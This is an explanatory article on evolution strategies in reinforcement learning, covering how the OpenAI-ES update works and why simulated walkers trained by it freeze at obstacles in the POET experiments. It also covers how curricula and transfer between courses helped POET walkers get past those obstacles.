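# Evolution strategies in reinforcement learning and their convergence to degenerate local optima

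## How evolution strategies train a policy, and what it means to get stuck

Evolution strategies (ES) are a family of optimisation methods that search for good values for a list of numbers. They perturb the current numbers at random, measure how well each perturbed version performs, and move the numbers towards the versions that did best. Students at the Technical University of Berlin devised the first of these methods in the 1960s to shape objects in a wind tunnel. Since 2017 researchers have also used them on a large scale in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards instead of from worked examples. They do well on many tasks, but on some the search gets stuck at a behaviour that collects only a little reward, such as a simulated walker freezing in front of an obstacle. Why it gets stuck there depends on what quantity the method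 is maximising.

### Policy, episode and return

In reinforcement learning, an agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations of its surroundings into actions. In the cases that follow, the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers written as a vector θ. OpenAI's blog post for general readers, *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), uses the video game Pong as its running example. The network takes in the screen's pixels and outputs the probabilities of moving the paddle up, down or not at all. A typical network of this kind has about a million parameters.

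One full game of Pong is an episode. The agent receives a positive reward when the ball gets past the opponent and a negative reward when it misses the ball. The sum of these rewards over the episode is the return, also called fitness in papers on evolutionary methods. F(θ) is the return of the policy with parameters θ.

ES uses only one number from each episode, its return. It does not use any information about which action earned the reward or when.

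### One update, step by step

The form of ES behind most of the cases is OpenAI-ES, which Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. It keeps a single current vector θ and repeats four steps:

1. Draw n random vectors ε₁, …, εₙ, each as long as θ, with every entry taken from a standard normal distribution.
2. For each εᵢ, run an episode with the perturbed parameters θ + σεᵢ and record the return Fᵢ.
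3. Replace the returns by weights that depend only on their order, from worst to best.
4. Add up the perturbations, each multiplied by its weight, and move θ a short way in the resulting direction.

Without step 3, the update reads

θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

where α is the learning rate, which sets the length of the move. The number σ is the noise width: it sets how far from θ the trials fall. The cloud of perturbed vectors around θ is the search distribution. For a sense of scale, when Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, trained a simulated humanoid this way, θ had about 167,000 entries, σ was 0.02 and every update consumed 10,000 episodes.

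Salimans and colleagues added three refinements to the basic formula. Mirrored sampling tries every perturbation ε together with its opposite −ε, so that only the difference between the two returns affects the update. Rank normalisation is step 3 above. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at each update, because a perturbation of fixed size would have too little effect if the parameters grew very large.

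As an example, let a policy have two parameters, θ = (0.50, −0.20), with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.01. Two mirrored pairs of perturbations give n = 4. The weights rise in equal steps from −1/2 for the worst return to +1/2 for the best.

| Perturbation ε | Parameters tried | Return | Weight by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, −0.6) | (0.60, −0.26) | 12 | +1/6 |
| (−1.0, 0.6) | (0.40, −0.14) | 8 | −1/2 |
| (0.2, 1.2) | (0.52, −0.08) | 300 | +1/2 |
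| (−0.2, −1.2) | (0.48, −0.32) | 10 | −1/6 |

The weighted perturbations add up to (0.8, 0.4). Dividing by nσ = 0.4 gives (2.0, 1.0), and multiplying by α gives a step of (0.02, 0.01). The new parameters are (0.52, −0.19).

With the raw returns as weights, the same four episodes would have produced a step of (1.55, 8.64), nearly ninety noise widths long. A smaller learning rate would shorten the step, but its direction would still be almost exactly that of the one episode that returned 300, even if that episode was a fluke. Salimans and colleagues rank the returns to avoid this. They mention in passing, without giving figures, that ranking also makes ES less prone to fall into local optima early in training.

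A drawback of ranking is that it ignores how far apart the returns are. The step would have been the same if the best episode had returned 13 instead of 300. A rare perturbation that solves the task outright therefore gets only the top weight, however large its return.

### What the update climbs

People often describe ES as gradient-free. The formula does follow a gradient, however, and a short derivation shows which one. Let z = θ + σε stand for one perturbed vector and p(z|θ) for its probability density, a Gaussian bell centred on θ. The average return over the whole cloud is

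J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)] = ∫ F(z) p(z|θ) dz

This is the smoothed objective. Inside the integral, θ appears only in the density. F(z) is just a number attached to the point z, and it does not change when the centre of the cloud moves. Differentiating with respect to θ therefore leaves F alone:

∇J(θ) = ∫ F(z) ∇p(z|θ) dz

The next step is the one that Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, call the log-likelihood trick. Since the gradient of log p is ∇p divided by p, one can write ∇p as p ∇log p. That turns the integral back into an average over the cloud, which sampling can estimate:

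∇J(θ) = E[F(z) ∇log p(z|θ)]

For a Gaussian of fixed width, log p(z|θ) equals −‖z − θ‖²/2σ² plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to θ is (z − θ)/σ², which is ε/σ. So

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε]

and the average over n samples is the sum in the update. On average, then, the unranked update points straight up the slope of J. With ranks in place of returns this no longer holds to the letter, because the sum then estimates the slope of a reshaped objective in which only the order of the returns counts.

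"Gradient-free" thus means only that the method doesn't differentiate through the policy or the environment. It differentiates the bell curve instead, whose formula is known. The return can therefore jump when a parameter crosses a threshold, and the actions can be a choice among a few buttons. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that J is smooth even where F has breaks, so long as F has a well-defined average.

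A traditional finite-difference method makes tiny changes to the parameters and compares scores to find the slope of the return at one point. ES also compares the scores of perturbed parameters, but it raises the average return across the whole cloud of them. Lehman and colleagues stress that the two aims nearly coincide when σ is very small and can differ when it is larger, so the width of the cloud affects where the search settles. ES can therefore move toward parameters where every member of the cloud does moderately well rather than ones where a few members do brilliantly and the rest fail.

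### Noise in the parameters and noise in the actions

In policy-gradient methods, the more common way to train a policy, the network outputs a probability for each action, and the agent samples an action at every time step. Training then makes the actions that led to good results more probable. ES instead draws its random noise once, before the episode begins, and keeps it fixed until the end. The perturbed policy can be deterministic, so the same input to the network always produces the same action within the episode.

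Evolution strategies explore by perturbing the policy network, which changes the agent's behavior consistently throughout an episode. For example, a perturbation that lengthens a robot's stride lengthens every stride in the episode. Adding fresh noise to the agent's actions at every step, as OpenAI notes, often just makes it jitter in place.

The other effect is on the variance of the gradient estimate. A policy-gradient estimate multiplies the return by a sum of terms ∇log p(aₜ), one for the action aₜ taken at each of the T time steps. Salimans and colleagues argue that when the return depends only weakly on any single action, these terms are roughly uncorrelated, so the variance of the estimate grows almost in proportion to T. ES makes one random draw per episode, so the corresponding term does not depend on T. Discounting later rewards or training a second network to predict future reward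 can reduce the variance of policy gradients, but either can bias the estimate when actions have long-lasting effects. The argument favours ES for long episodes with late rewards, but it assumes that both methods explore about equally well, which is not always true.

ES can improve on θ only if some perturbed network obtains a better return. On some Atari games, Salimans and colleagues found that the perturbed networks tended to choose the same action whatever was on the screen. They largely fixed this with virtual batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using statistics from a fixed batch of observations. This makes an untrained network respond to small differences in the image. For some robot tasks, they divided each action's continuous range into ten bins so that a small change in the parameters could change the movement abruptly.

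Such measures did not help everywhere. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must fetch a key early in the first level. According to OpenAI, random actions occasionally reach the key but a random network almost never does, and ES finished with a score of zero on that game. A plausible reason is that reaching the key requires a specific sequence of different moves. Noise in the actions can produce that sequence by chance, whereas changing the weights alters the network's response to every screen at once.

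### From the wind tunnel to language models

Evolution strategies began as a way to escape a local optimum. In June 1964, students in Berlin, including Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, were trying to minimise the drag of a jointed plate in an air stream. The best shape was flat, but adjusting one joint at a time always ended in an S-shaped fold, as did a simple gradient method. Small random changes to all the joints together got past the fold. Beyer and Schwefel (2002) recall in *Evolution strategies* that the procedure had only two rules: change all variables at once, at random and mostly by small amounts, and keep the new setting if it is no worse than the old one.

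In his 1965 diploma thesis, Schwefel tested the procedure on a two-dimensional mathematical test surface, a parabolic ridge, using discrete steps. These steps could leave the search stuck at a local optimum, a point whose nearest neighbours were all worse, because improving required a larger jump than the step distribution was likely, or perhaps even able, to produce. The remedy was to use continuous variables and Gaussian perturbations, which OpenAI-ES still uses.

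Over the following decades researchers moved from one parent and one offspring to whole populations, and let the search adjust its own step sizes. The best-known of the resulting methods is CMA-ES, published by Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier in 2001, which learns the shape of the Gaussian cloud as well as its position. Natural evolution strategies, which Wierstra and colleagues developed from 2008, are the source of the derivation above. They can also adapt the cloud's width and shape, and they measure a step by how much it changes the distribution rather than the parameters. Local optima remained a problem, and for surfaces with many peaks the 2011 paper proposes restarting from fresh random seeds, giving the first run a fifth of the available time, the second a fifth of what remains, and so on.

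Salimans and colleagues simplified this method by fixing σ, because they saw no benefit from adapting it, and moving only the centre of the cloud. Their version could run across many computers at once. Computers that share their random seeds can regenerate one another's perturbations, so each has to send the others only a single number per episode. With 1,440 processor cores, the method taught a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes, compared with about 11 hours on one 18-core machine. On 51 Atari games, an hour of training beat the published scores of A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning method of the time, on 23 games and fell short on 28. ES needed three to ten times as much data as A3C to match it on most games.

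They also claimed that ES explores better than TRPO, a policy-gradient method, because their ES-trained humanoids learned to walk sideways or backwards, gaits they never observed with TRPO. This is evidence that ES finds different solutions across runs, but not that a single run can leave a poor one. A year later, *Back to Basics* (2018) tested a simpler, textbook ES on Atari. It reported that ES learned to exploit the environment in some games and did much better than traditional reinforcement learning, but got stuck in suboptimal local minima in others.

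For some years ES was used only for networks with at most a few million parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied it to all the parameters of language models with up to eight billion parameters, using only 30 perturbations per update and leaving out rank normalisation, mirrored sampling and weight decay. Sarkar and colleagues instead reduced the compute each perturbation needs, so that they could try over a million at once. By August 2026, *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) listed half a dozen follow-up studies and described ES as an attractive alternative to reinforcement learning for such models. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) examines how much the models deteriorate as ES training continues.

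### Ways of being stuck

Writers on the subject use several terms for a search that has stopped short, sometimes interchangeably. The terms describe different things.

A local optimum is a set of parameters from which no nearby change raises the objective, though better parameters exist further away. For ES the objective is J, the average return over the cloud, so ES can be stuck at a local optimum even while some of its samples solve the task. Suppose standing at the edge of a gap returns 100, clearing the gap returns 300 and falling in returns 0. If every policy in the cloud jumps and one in ten gets across, J is 30, whereas J is 100 if they all stand still. Jumping gives a higher J only if more than a third of the cloud gets across.

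A plateau is a region where the objective is flat, so the sampled returns do not differ and give no information about which way to move θ. Around a local optimum the returns do differ, because the surrounding parameters perform worse. Montezuma's Revenge is close to a plateau for ES, since nearly every perturbed network scores nothing. After a small displacement from a local optimum, the updates tend to bring θ back, but on a plateau they do not. If the program breaks ties between equal returns arbitrarily, rank normalisation makes θ follow a random walk on a plateau, because it assigns high and low weights to episodes that were equally good.

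A task's reward is deceptive when following its short-term increases leads away from the best behaviour. For example, if a robot is rewarded for reducing its straight-line distance to a goal and a wall stands in the way, it earns more by moving up to the wall and is penalised for taking the detour around it. Deception creates local optima, but a search can also reach a local optimum without it. OpenAI's humanoids all walked, but with different gaits, which OpenAI attributes to the runs ending in different local optima.

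A run has converged prematurely when it stops improving well below the best attainable return. The cause can be a local optimum, a plateau, or the settings of the search itself. Beyer and Schwefel describe runs that stagnate because the step size shrank too far before the search reached the optimum. OpenAI-ES avoids this by keeping σ fixed. Parameters that grew without limit would have a similar effect, so it uses weight decay to limit their growth.

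Degenerate behaviour secures some reward or avoids a penalty without attempting the task. It is not always a failure of the search. If the penalty for falling is so heavy that no attainable way of crossing makes up for the risk, standing still is the best policy under that reward. An optimiser that finds this policy has worked correctly, and the fault lies in how the reward was written. To show that the search failed, one has to show that the same kind of policy could have earned a better return in the same environment.

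## A walking robot that freezes in front of obstacles

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) introduced an algorithm in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that generates obstacle courses while training simulated walkers on them. As a control experiment, they took courses that POET had generated and solved, and ran ES from scratch on each to test whether it could solve them without POET. The walkers moved forward a little way, stopped at an obstacle, such as the edge of a gap, and stayed there until time ran out.

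### The walker and its reward

The walker is a two-dimensional hull on two legs, with a motor at each hip and knee. It has to cross generated terrain from left to right. At every time step, its policy receives 24 numbers. Ten are simulated lidar readings, which measure the distance to the terrain. The rest give the hull's angle and angular velocity, its horizontal and vertical speed, the position and speed of each joint, and whether each leg is touching the ground. Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker*, the reference page for the standard version of the environment, notes that these numbers include no coordinates. The policy therefore can't directly observe how far along the course the walker is, but the lidar detects a drop or a wall ahead.

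The policy is a small network with two hidden layers of 40 units each, about 2,800 parameters. It outputs four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each motor. It has no memory, so when the robot stops at a gap, it must be responding to its current sensor readings.

The reward for one time step is −100 if the walker falls, and otherwise

130 × Δx − 5 × Δ(hull angle) − 0.00035 × torque

where Δx is the distance the walker moved forward in that step. Over an episode the first terms add up to 130 times the net distance, so stepping back and forth earns nothing. The costs of tilting the hull and of using the motors are small. The formula contains no bonus for staying upright, unlike the rewards in some later cases, but it also contains no charge for waiting. An episode ends when the walker falls, when it reaches the far end, or after 2,000 time steps.

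According to Gymnasium, a walker that crosses the entire standard course scores 300 points or more. Wang and colleagues counted a course as solved when the walker reached the far end with at least 230 points, which in their experience required a reasonably efficient gait.

### Twenty-five runs, all stuck

The experiment used five courses: wide gaps, rugged hills, high stumps, a descending staircase with oversized steps, and rough ground with both gaps and stumps. ES ran five times on each course, with different random seeds and starting parameters, for up to 16,000 updates per run. Each update evaluated 512 perturbed networks and ranked their returns. The noise width σ started at 0.1 and shrank by 0.1% per update until it reached 0.01.

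| Course | Best score in five ES runs | Share of a 300-point crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 | 6% |
| Rugged hills | 39.6 | 13% |
| High stumps | 13.6 | 5% |
| Descending staircase | 24.0 | 8% |
| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 | 6% |

On each course the five scores lay so close together that their spread is hard to see on the published plot.

The small positive scores suggest that the walkers moved forward and then stopped. A walker that fell and still finished on 17.9 would have had to earn about 118 points before falling, more than a third of a full crossing. The recorded behaviour confirms that they stopped. On the course with wide gaps, the walker slowly stretches out one foot until it touches the bottom of the first wide gap, then balances without moving until the episode ends. Reaching into the gap presumably carries the hull slightly further forward, and any forward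 progress earns points. If so, the walker collects nearly all the reward it can get without risking a fall.

POET had produced networks with the same layout that scored above 230 on all of these courses, by training walkers on easier terrain first and moving them from course to course. Better policies therefore existed under the same reward, and the robot stood still because the search failed to find them.

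Wang and colleagues call the frozen walker a local optimum based on its behaviour and scores. They do not report how perturbed copies of the frozen networks performed. However, a rough calculation from the reward formula can help explain why a search would stay there.

### Why standing still holds the search

Without the small penalties for tilt and torque, the returns on the course with wide gaps are about −100 for a walker that falls over at the start, 0 for one that stands there, 18 for one that walks to the first gap and stops, and −82 for one that walks to the gap and falls in. A search that starts from networks that make the walker fall can improve through small changes from −100 to 0 and then to 18. Trying to cross the gap then usually lowers the return to about −82, which is worse than standing at the start.

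The following model is only an illustration of how often an attempt would have to succeed for ES to move towards it. Its rewards come from the formula and scores above, but the success rates are hypothetical.

Suppose the current policy stops at the edge. Most of the perturbed networks stop there too, but a few attempt the crossing. A fraction p of those attempts succeed and gain V more points, while the others fall and lose 100. Compared with stopping, an attempt changes the return on average by

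pV − 100(1 − p)

which is positive when p > 100/(100 + V).

If one success let the robot finish the course, V would be about 212, the difference between 18 and the threshold of 230, and attempts would raise the average return once p exceeded 0.32. But a network that has only just managed to cross one gap soon reaches another. If it stops there after gaining perhaps 20 points, V is 20 and p must exceed 0.83 for attempts to raise the average return.

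If a walker tries every gap instead of stopping, and clears each with probability r, each gap it reaches changes its expected return by 20r − 100(1 − r). Carrying on therefore helps only when r is above 0.83, however many gaps follow.

This calculation uses raw returns, but the ES runs ranked them, which changes the result. Suppose 12 of the 512 networks attempt the crossing, and 4 get across while 8 fall. With V = 212, the successes gain 848 points in total and the falls lose 800, so the attempts come out slightly ahead on raw returns. With ranks, the 4 successes get weights near +1/2 and the 8 falls near −1/2. The 500 frozen walkers fill the middle ranks, where the weights average almost zero. The weights of the 12 attempts add up to about −2, so the update tends to move θ away from whatever those networks had in common.

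With ranks, an attempt therefore helps only when p is above 0.5. The size of V doesn't matter, because ranking keeps only the order of the returns. The number of networks that make the attempt doesn't matter either, as long as every frozen walker ranks below the successes and above the falls.

| Penalty for a fall | Gain from a success (V) | Break-even p on raw returns | Break-even p with ranks |
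|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 212 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 212 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

With the actual penalty of 100, ranking makes the search more likely to adopt an attempt that gains a little and less likely to adopt one that gains a lot. Salimans and colleagues remark that ranking makes ES less prone to local optima early in training, which fits the effect on small gains but not on large ones.

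A competent jumper would exceed all of these thresholds, but ES has to find jumpers among slightly altered copies of a network that stands still. To cross a wide gap, a copy's weights must produce a run-up, a take-off and a landing together, while a single badly timed step is enough to fall in. For these copies, p is probably close to zero, far below every figure in the table except perhaps 0.05.

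### What a smaller penalty would change

An obvious remedy is to reduce the penalty for falling. This should work on raw returns, at least in the model, where cutting the penalty from 100 to 10 lowers the break-even point from 0.83 to 0.33 for a single gap and from 0.32 to 0.05 for the rest of the course.

When scores are replaced by ranks, the same cut from 100 points to 10 has no effect for a single gap, because a walker that loses 10 points still ranks below all the frozen ones and gets the same low weight as if it had lost 100.

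For a walker that tries one gap after another, lowering the penalty for falling helps only up to a point. At 20 points per gap and a penalty of 100, a walker that eventually falls outscores a frozen one only if it has cleared at least six gaps. To do that more than half of the time, it must clear each gap with a probability above 0.89. With a penalty of 10, it needs to clear only one gap, and the required probability drops to 0.5. Cutting the penalty from 10 to 1 would not lower either requirement.

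The ranking changes again only when the penalty is so small that slight differences in score between frozen walkers can outweigh it. These differences arise because the walkers do not all stop in the same place or use the same torque. Without any penalty, a walker that topples forward into the gap could outrank one that stands at the edge, because its hull has travelled further. ES might then learn to lunge into the first gap, which would bring it no closer to crossing the course. Wang and colleagues used a penalty of 100 in all their runs, so their results do not test these predictions.

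A better way to help a ranked search is to raise p, by making the obstacles easier or by starting from a network that already has part of the skill. Changing the penalty makes a difference only once some of the perturbed networks can jump.

### The standard course, which ES can solve

The fall penalty alone does not make ES freeze. The standard "Hardcore" version of the same environment also has stumps, pits and stairs and deducts 100 points for a fall, but David Ha, then a researcher at Google Brain, solved it with ES in 2017.

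A year later, Ha (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, repeated the experiment ten times using a method closely related to OpenAI-ES and a network the same size as the one in the POET study. Each run's trained walker was tested on 100 random terrains. Their average scores ranged from 279 to 313, with a mean of 300 across the ten runs. Six of the ten reached 300, the score usually required to solve the task, and all ten scored far above a walker that freezes at the first obstacle. The run that Ha describes in detail solved the course in under 4,600 updates, which took 40 hours on a 96-core machine.

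Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ES copes with the standard course, and they attribute the difference to the size of the obstacles. The standard course has stumps at most 2.0 units high, gaps at most 3.0 units wide, and a roughness setting of 1.0. They call a POET course "challenging" if its maximum stump height is at least 2.4, its maximum gap width is at least 6.0, or its roughness is at least 4.5, which are 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the standard values.

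In the model, smaller obstacles mean a higher p, because a walker can clear a narrow gap with a slightly longer stride, which a small change to the weights can produce. Another of Ha's experiments fits this explanation. When the search could also alter the dimensions of the walker's legs, it mostly made them longer and thinner, and it solved the standard course in under 1,400 updates. The terrain and the penalty were unchanged, but the new body could presumably get over the obstacles more easily. The speed comparison is based on only one run with fixed legs and one with adjustable legs, although the average score over ten runs also rose, from 300 to 326.

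The two studies differed in more than obstacle size. The standard course generates new terrain for every episode, so a poor network can score well on an easy stretch and a good one can fail on a hard stretch. Ha therefore ran every perturbed network on 16 different terrains and used the average return. Each update took 16 times as much computation, but the averaging made a large difference. In the 2017 experiments, when each network was scored on a single episode, the best walker averaged only 220 to 230 points over 100 trials.

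Averaging over episodes also changes the effect of ranking. Suppose a perturbed network clears the obstacles on 40 per cent of random terrains, gaining 212 points each time and losing 100 otherwise. It outranks a frozen walker 40 per cent of the time when ranked on a single episode. If its returns are averaged over 16 episodes, it needs at least six successes to come out ahead, which happens about 67 per cent of the time. The success rate it needs to outrank the frozen walker half the time falls from 0.5 to about 0.35, close to the break-even figure for raw returns. Averaging helps here because a success gains much more than a fall loses. If a success gained only 20 points, averaging would raise the required success rate from 0.5 to about 0.84.

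This kind of averaging would probably have made no difference on the POET courses. Wang and colleagues stored a random seed with every course to reproduce its terrain exactly, and a deterministic network that starts from the same position on identical terrain walks the same way each time. Fixed terrain may also have hurt the search. Random terrain includes easy stretches, where a walker that can clear only small obstacles earns some reward for doing so. If the first gap on a fixed course is too wide, that walker earns nothing for being able to cross a narrow one.

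The two searches also set the width of their noise differently. Ha's method adapts a separate width for each parameter, and widens it when the better samples lie more than one standard deviation from the centre. The POET study's schedule narrowed the width, σ, regardless of the returns, and reached the minimum of 0.01 after about 2,300 of the 16,000 updates. If a walker had frozen by then, the remaining six-sevenths of the run tested only slight variations of it.

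### How much the failures establish

Five failures in five runs on a course could still be partly bad luck. If ES had a 45 per cent chance of escaping on each run, all five runs would fail about one time in twenty. Treating the five courses as equivalent gives 25 failures in 25 runs, and the same reasoning then puts the chance of escape below about 11 per cent. Wang and colleagues report a statistical test in which ES scores significantly lower than POET on each course. POET supplied only one score per course, so the test relies on that score being typical of what POET would achieve. Because the gap is about 200 points, the test adds little to the raw scores.

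All 25 runs used the same settings, including the noise schedule, population size and penalty. Under those settings, ES reliably produced walkers that froze on these courses, but it might not with larger perturbations or a larger population. The study also did not train walkers directly on these courses with a policy-gradient method, so the freezing may not be peculiar to ES.

The walkers also received less training than it appears. Wang and colleagues describe 16,000 updates as twice what Ha allowed, but Ha's paper gives 10,000 updates for the standard course. Each update tested 192 networks on 16 terrains each, for a total of about 31 million episodes. If each network ran one episode per update, 16,000 updates with 512 networks come to about 8 million. Even the run that solved the standard course within 4,600 updates may have needed some 14 million. More training might not have freed the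 frozen walkers, especially with σ at its minimum, but the experiment does not rule out that it could have.

The choice of courses also favoured POET, because the researchers picked them from those POET had already solved. This was unavoidable in a study of an algorithm that invents its own tasks, but it means the five courses are not a fair sample of difficult terrain.

POET also reset σ to 0.1 and the learning rate to its starting value whenever it created a new course or moved a network to a different one, while the ES-only runs had no such resets. Some of POET's success may therefore have come from repeatedly returning to a wide search rather than from the easier courses along the way. Running ES on the same five courses with periodic resets of σ would help separate these explanations.

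## Growing the obstacle course together with the walker

POET got walkers across courses where walkers trained with plain ES froze, without changing ES itself. It succeeded because a walker started a hard course with parameters that already worked on a slightly easier one, instead of random parameters.

### How POET makes and fills its courses

In the version Wang and colleagues tested, POET keeps a list of up to 20 courses, each with its own network. The list begins with flat ground and a random network. At every iteration, each network gets one ES update on its course. At intervals, the program also creates new courses and copies networks from one course to another.

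A course is defined by numbers that set the ranges of stump height, gap width and step height, the number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. To create a new course, POET picks one whose walker scores at least 200, changes some of its numbers slightly and generates fresh terrain. The first gaps are at most 0.8 units wide, and one change raises that limit by 0.4. Reaching gaps of 6.0 units therefore takes at least 13 more generations of courses, and a walker has to score at least 200 in each generation before the next can begin.

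POET makes up to 512 candidate courses in a round and tries a copy of the parent's network on each. It discards a candidate if the copy scores below 50 or above 300. It then ranks the remaining candidates by novelty, which is the average distance between a course's numbers and those of its five nearest neighbours among all the courses admitted so far. Working down the ranking, it tries the networks from all the other courses on each candidate, pairs the candidate with the best one, and admits it only if that network scores between 50 and 300. When the list is full, POET drops the oldest courses.

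POET regularly runs the same kind of trial among the established courses, testing every network on every other course, both unchanged and after a single ES update on that course. If the best candidate outscores the course's current network, a copy of the candidate replaces it.

### Why a walker that arrives with a skill keeps moving

Standing at the edge of the first gap is still a local optimum on a POET course, but the arriving network starts away from it. Suppose the network can clear gaps of 5.6 units and now meets one of 6.0. Nearly all of its perturbed copies run up and jump. Few or none freeze at the edge and outrank the ones that fall, so the update mostly compares jumps with one another and favours those that reach the far side. In the previous section's model, the success rate p starts high instead of close to zero.

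The minimum score of 50 makes such a start likely. Plain ES never scored above 39.6 on the five courses where it froze, so POET rejects a course if its best walker does no better there than the frozen ones did. A fall deducts 100 points, so to pass the test, a walker that falls must first have earned 150, about half of a 300-point crossing. One that stays upright must have covered about a sixth of the course. The protection is incomplete because the test scores only the unperturbed network, while ES samples around it with σ = 0.1, and many of those copies may fall.

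Transfer between established courses is a less reliable way out of a freeze, because it compares walkers by their returns, which include the penalty for falling. At 20 points per gap, a transferred walker that falls must first have cleared six gaps to replace a frozen one, so a walker that has only half learned to jump will usually fail to replace it.

Transfer can also improve a walker that is already crossing its course. In one run, the walker on flat ground had learned to move forward in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET created a new course with low stumps and gave it a copy of the walker's network. The crouching walker kept stumbling there, and over several hundred updates it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, the standing network moved back to the flat course and replaced the crouching one. After 3,000 iterations it scored 349. When Wang and colleagues trained the crouching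 network on the flat course for 3,000 iterations without transfer, it kept its gait and scored 309.

Since both walkers crossed the same flat course, the 40 points must come mainly from lower penalties for tilt and motor use. The crouch was a local optimum but not degenerate behaviour, since it scored 309, well above the 230 needed to solve a course. It was a local optimum only on flat ground. Among stumps, a slightly more upright posture presumably prevents some falls, so ES moves toward it. The example shows how training on another task and then returning to the first can help, but it is a single case that the researchers selected.

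### A single curriculum with the same number of updates

POET might owe its success simply to starting with easy courses. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave ES a single sequence of courses leading from flat ground to a chosen target. At each stage, every obstacle setting either stayed the same or moved one step towards its target value, with equal probability. The walker moved to the next course when it scored 200, as in POET. The run could use as many ES updates as POET had used on the target and its direct line of ancestors.

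The researchers took two targets at each of three difficulty levels from each of three POET runs. A "challenging" course met one of the thresholds for stump height, gap width and roughness, a "very challenging" course two, and an "extremely challenging" course all three. They tried to reach each target five times with the single curriculum, which often solved the easiest level but failed at the two harder ones.

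This shows that easier courses help and that one fixed route through them is not enough. However, the budgets were less equal than they sound. POET trained up to 20 networks at a time, while the control got only as many updates as POET made along the one line that led to the target. The researchers also chose their targets from the lines that had succeeded, out of the many that POET could try at once.

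As a rough calculation, if each of the 30 control runs at the hardest level had a 5 per cent chance of success, all 30 would fail about one time in five. With the same chance, at least one of 20 independent lines would succeed 64 per cent of the time. We therefore can't tell from the control whether POET benefited from exchanging networks or merely from making many attempts.

### Removing the transfers

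Three further runs disabled all transfers but still followed many lines of courses in parallel, with every new course inheriting its parent's network. Parallel attempts alone were not enough to create and solve any extremely challenging courses, and the courses that these runs did solve covered significantly less of the range of possible terrain.

Each run of the full version made about 19,000 attempts to replace a course's network with one from another course. Each attempt tested the networks from all the other courses, and between 49 and 54 per cent of attempts led to a replacement.

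Each replacement also reset σ to its starting value. With about 19,000 attempted replacements across 20 courses over 25,200 iterations, the walker on each course was replaced about once every 53 iterations on average, and σ shrinks by only about 5 per cent in that time.

The runs without transfer therefore lacked both imported skills and frequent returns to a wide search. The crouching walker suggests that imported skills matter, since the transfer brought a recognisable new posture, but that case can't explain the results of whole runs.

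### What Enhanced POET changed

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, took the high replacement rate as a sign of many false positives. In the original version, a visitor could replace the resident by beating one of its recent scores, either at once or after one update. The new rule required the visitor to beat the best of the resident's last five scores both before and after the update. The replacement rate fell from 50 to 22 per cent, but POET still created and solved courses of the same variety and difficulty, with about 80 per cent as many ES updates. More than half of the earlier replacements had apparently been unnecessary.

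Enhanced POET also measures novelty differently. The original compared the numbers that defined two courses, which works only if someone has chosen numbers that matter. Enhanced POET runs all its current and past walkers on each course and ranks them from worst to best. Two courses count as different if they rank the walkers differently. For example, a walker that holds one leg high wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but it may come first among tall stumps. This measure can compare courses that no short list of numbers describes, but on the original terrain POET needed 82 per cent more updates to achieve the same results with it.

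That allowed a richer course generator, a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. The original POET largely stopped producing new solvable challenges after about 20,000 iterations, because its few obstacle types allowed little further variety. The enhanced version was still producing them at 60,000, though somewhat more slowly.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with direct training and added PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. They took 15 target courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs. On each course, they trained ES and PPO both from scratch and through a curriculum that began with flat ground and moved towards the target's shape in steps of 2 per cent. Each control received as many simulated time steps as POET had used on the target and its ancestors, including the transfer trials.

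ES and PPO could both solve early targets, but neither solved the late ones from scratch. The gradual curriculum also did significantly worse than POET on the late targets. Failure on such terrain is therefore not unique to ES. It isn't clear from the published scores whether PPO failed by freezing, because a walker that keeps falling would also count as a failure.

### The price and the missing guarantee

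One run of the original POET took about ten days on 256 processor cores, or about 61,000 core-hours. Enhanced POET took about 12 days on 750 cores, or 216,000 core-hours. Ha's ES run on the standard course used fewer than 4,000 core-hours. A POET run yields solutions to many courses, so this comparison is unfair to POET if one wants variety, but someone who needs a walker for one particular course still has to run the computation for all the others.

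That person also can't be sure of getting the walker. POET follows whatever new courses its walkers can nearly manage, and nothing steers it towards a given target, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. All the comparisons above used courses that POET had already solved, so they show that it can solve courses that other methods can't, but not how often it would solve a hard course that someone had specified in advance. A fairer test of that would fix the target courses before the run.

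Solving many courses does not produce a walker that can handle them all. In the 2020 study, most walkers from the first 80 courses of a run did well only on courses close to their own when tested on one another's terrain. They often failed even on courses that POET had created earlier.

POET also needs a way to vary the task gradually without making it impossible. The walking courses suit it because most courses the generator can produce are solvable, and the reward rises with every step forward. In *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022) adapted POET to a maze game in which the player has to carry a key to a door and avoid or kill monsters. A random change to a level can make it unwinnable, for instance by walling off the key. Their system, PINSKY, therefore admits a level only if a planning program can win it and a player choosing random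 moves can't. This check requires a simulator fast enough for the planner to search many moves ahead.

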